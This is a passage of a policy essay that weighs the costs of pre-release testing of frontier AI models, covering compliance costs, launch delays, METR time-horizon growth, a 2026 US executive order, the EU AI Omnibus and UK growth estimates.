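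Legal compliance costs more than that, but the available estimates are a poor guide to the cost for frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites compliance costs under the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000, or up to 17% of development costs. These figures date back to the Commission's 2021 proposal and concern high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The researchers who produced the 17% figure later explained that it applied only to a company with no quality controls of its own.

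The cost of compliance is a serious objection to rules on ordinary uses of AI but a weak one to testing frontier models. A bill of €400,000 could ruin a start-up that spends €1 million on a hiring tool, but it would have been about 1% of the cost of training GPT-4. A frontier developer's assessment under the Code of Practice probably costs far more, because the company needs specialists and outside evaluators for months. But even €20 million would be about 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

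Delaying a launch is much more expensive than testing. Suppose a new model will bring in an extra $300 million a month for six months, until its successor replaces it. A 30-day delay would cost the developer up to $300 million, 6,000 times the price of those 300 test attempts.

The developer loses that sum only once, not with every model. If the successor also waits 30 days, the first model stays on sale a month longer and still earns for six months. The company stays one month behind where it would have been, which matters little if its competitors are delayed too but a great deal if they aren't. This is a problem for a voluntary system, in which a careful developer may wait while a rival launches.

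### How much AI improves in 30 days

Opponents of a waiting period can point to how fast the technology moves. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. In 30 days they grow by a factor of:

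2^(30/110) ≈ 1.21

So a 30-day wait equals growth of about 21%. A wait of 14 days equals about 9%, and one of 90 days about 76%.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the 30-day figure between about 19% and 23%. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

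The practical value of a 21% increase in task length is harder to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that can handle tasks 21% longer is therefore not 21% more able, and certainly not 21% more useful to a business.

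The developer also continues work on its next model during the wait, while its customers use one whose time horizon is about 17% shorter than it would otherwise have been (1 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 0.83). A law firm that drafts contracts with AI would hardly notice the difference, but a security team trying to find flaws before attackers do might. That is a good reason to give defenders access to a model before everyone else.

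The same growth rate is also a reason to test often. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models tested in the summer will have time horizons less than half as long as those of models on sale by Christmas.

### Whether rules drive AI companies away

A rule can drive a company out of a country only if the company can escape the rule by leaving. The AI Act binds any developer that sells in the EU, so Mistral would still have to comply if it moved from Paris to Texas and kept its European customers. A developer can avoid the Act's duties only by staying out of the EU market, in which case European users get the model late or never.

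The best-known delays to AI launches in the EU involved privacy and competition rules, not tests for dangerous capabilities. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries, because Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The duty to assess systemic risks didn't begin until August 2025, after both launches.

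In June 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's models also interrupted access. A fair test of the AI Act would compare launch dates in Europe and the United States before and after August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, and exclude delays caused by privacy law, competition law or US policy.

Investment figures also give little support to the first claim. According to Stanford University's *AI Index*, private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and about $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain had no AI law at the time, so light regulation was not enough to attract similar sums. California has had binding duties for frontier developers since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. But neither comparison shows that rules are harmless. California's rules are mild, and investors also care about energy prices, the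 supply of engineers and the size of the local capital market. A strict licensing system might have effects that nobody has yet been able to observe.

### The order Trump declined to sign

The American government worked out its compromise between testing and speed over two weeks in the spring of 2026. Late on Tuesday 19 May, the White House sent companies a draft executive order on advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, though SiliconANGLE describes this period as a minimum and not, as most other accounts do, a maximum. Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives beside him.

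Trump called off the signing of his AI executive order a few hours before the ceremony, while some of the executives were still travelling to Washington. David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. One of Axios' sources explained the decision by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

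According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks worried that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly told officials that he wouldn't oppose the plan.

Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies were trying to catch up, did not. Commercial interest may partly explain the split, since a company that already shares its models with government testers gives up less by agreeing to do so than one that doesn't.

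The White House was divided too. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the objectors found support among officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Yet the council's director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested a week earlier that the government might license AI models much as it approves drugs, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him for it. Outside the administration, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had just signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before their release.

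Two smaller objections look stronger in hindsight than the main one. An industry source asked why the Treasury should lead on software flaws when other agencies had more expertise, and whether companies could share a model with allied governments while American officials were examining it. Four months later, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers because American officials were examining them.

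Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes: the government would get 30 days' access to a model before it goes to trusted partners, down from 90, and officials would consult NIST through the commerce secretary. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly the vice president's counsel, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

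That seems too dismissive of the first change. At METR's rate of progress, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 reduces the growth that a waiting customer misses from about 76% to 21%. But Cooksey is right that the order did not resolve Sacks's deeper worry. It rules out mandatory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most companies join, and that companies that don't join may face informal pressure.

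That summer's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 suggest that a lighter process doesn't necessarily mean less delay. A company can plan for a 30-day review, but not for a letter that arrives three days after a launch. In July, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which businesses that dislike regulation may like even less than clear rules.

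### What the EU postponed and what it kept

European politicians began to worry about the burden of their rules soon after the AI Act became law. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Legislators separated the part on AI and hurried it through because many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

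The European Parliament approved the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The proposals on data protection and cyber security were still under negotiation then, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

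The main change is a delay to the rules for high-risk AI. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. AI inside products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, one year longer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that some member states had not yet set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to spend money guessing what compliance meant.

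The Omnibus also permanently reduced some requirements. Companies need only support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it. Fewer AI components count as safety components, and machinery now falls largely under its own sector's rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets now get some of the relief previously reserved for smaller firms, including simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. But legislators also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

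Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties on general-purpose models. They do not change the articles that define a model with systemic risk and require its developer to assess it. But the Commission can no longer give a code of practice legal force across the EU by approving it, and must instead publish its opinion on whether the code is adequate.

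The EU has given relief mostly to the many companies that use AI in ordinary products, and kept the full duties for the few that build frontier models. That fits the evidence on costs fairly well, because fixed costs hurt small firms most. But people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits must wait longer for protection against bad automated decisions. The gain to business may also be smaller than it looks, since White & Case advises clients that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work they have to do.

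The Omnibus could still weaken frontier assessment indirectly. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that developers build on their own models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new text, the office should have adequate resources, but the ordinary budget process determines the amount. If funding doesn't increase with these duties, the 36 people who evaluate models may have to compete for support with colleagues who supervise chatbots and search engines.

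### Growth and safety in British policy

British governments have called their approach to technology regulation "pro-innovation" since 2021. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the phrase to Boris Johnson's government, which wanted to show that Britain could regulate more lightly outside the EU. Under its policy, existing regulators would deal with AI where people used it, and would focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the distinction between high and hypothetical risks harder to defend, and the next year Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute.

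In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee argued that Britain would become dependent on foreign companies unless it paid more attention to AI's opportunities and near-term harms. The committee considered fears about human extinction exaggerated, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

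The committee's report asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, although people sometimes cite it as a case against assessment. The committee also objected to the government's neglect of start-ups, computing power and copyright, and feared that large developers would shape the rules to suit themselves. Its view of the technology is more dated, because models have since become much better at hacking.

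Labour tried to pursue growth and safety together. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted its 50 recommendations. The plan proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and zones where companies could build data centres faster. It also recommended expanding the AI Safety Institute and asked every regulator to report each year on what it had done to support AI-driven growth.

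The institute got its money, but the promised law on frontier models did not appear. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and Ritchie and colleagues were still waiting for it that July. Ministers have since given other reasons for the delay, but their priorities have not changed. The government funds assessment publicly and avoids imposing it on the companies it hopes to attract.

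Voluntary testing gives Britain some of the benefits of both assessment and support for innovation at little expense. It creates no paperwork for small firms, and the institute brings skilled people to London. But this choice assumes that a law would damage growth, and the parliamentary committee that scrutinises business policy now argues the opposite. The committee also suggests that Britain could earn money by exporting AI assurance, the service of checking AI systems for others.

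### Checking the £400 billion

To support its case, the committee says AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. That would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

The arithmetic is sound. If 1.3% of the economy is £38 billion, the whole economy is about £2.92 trillion, which is close to its actual size. Ten years of extra growth at that rate gives:

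£2.92 trillion × (1.013^10 − 1) ≈ £403 billion

Each year's £38 billion gain adds to the gains of earlier years, so by the tenth year the extra output in that year alone is about £400 billion. *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, by the consultancy BCG, also gives £400 billion as the low end of its range, but that figure is the total gain over the decade. Counted the same way, the committee's top figure would be about £2.2 trillion.

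The "up to" figure is also the top of a wide range. At the low end, 0.4 points a year, the first year's gain would be about £12 billion and the economy would be about £119 billion larger after ten years, less than a third of the headline figure. Both ends assume that AI doesn't change how many hours people work. If companies use it to employ fewer people, productivity could rise by 1.3 points a year while output rises by less.

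The range comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues. They multiply how much AI speeds up a task by the share of tasks it can help with and the share of firms that use it in their core business. At the low end, firms adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, and its abilities stay close to those of 2023. At the high end, it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and can do more. The £400 billion is an estimate of what Britain could gain if adoption goes well, for whatever reason. It can't be evidence that guardrails produce growth, because the model has no term for trust or safety assessment.

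It can still be used to estimate how much trust would have to raise adoption to make up for delays caused by assessment. In the fastest scenario, about 60% of British firms use AI in their core business by 2034, and the gain is proportional to that share. One extra percentage point of adoption would then be worth roughly £7 billion of output in the tenth year, about a hundred times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. If assessment made every new model arrive in Britain a month late, and the whole economy fell a month behind as a result, the loss would be a twelfth of a year's extra growth, or about £3.6 billion in the tenth year. Assessment would make up for that loss if the trust it created raised adoption by about half a percentage point.

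This calculation is generous to opponents of assessment, since most firms take years to adopt a technology and a month's delay to a model wouldn't set them back a month. But a half-point fall in adoption would lose as much as a half-point rise would gain, and nobody has measured whether assessment raises or lowers adoption.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In a poll of Republican voters that Kahn cites, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published the poll. Even if its figures are accurate, people who want AI tested may not be ready to use it afterwards. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people evidently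 use AI without trusting it. In 2023, British firms gave the Office for National Statistics more practical reasons for not using AI. The most common was difficulty in finding a use for it (39%), followed by cost and a lack of skills.

Official approval doesn't always create trust. European regulators examined genetically modified foods at length and found that the ones they approved were as safe as ordinary crops, but many shoppers still refused to buy them and supermarkets took them off the shelves.

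The trust argument is more persuasive when it concerns accidents. A manager who has never heard of the AI Security Institute won't buy more software because of its tests, but might well stop using AI agents after one shuts down a hospital. Testers protect adoption if they find the weakness that would have caused such an accident. Surveys of why firms adopt AI won't capture this benefit, because nobody notices an accident that was prevented, but it could easily exceed half a percentage point.
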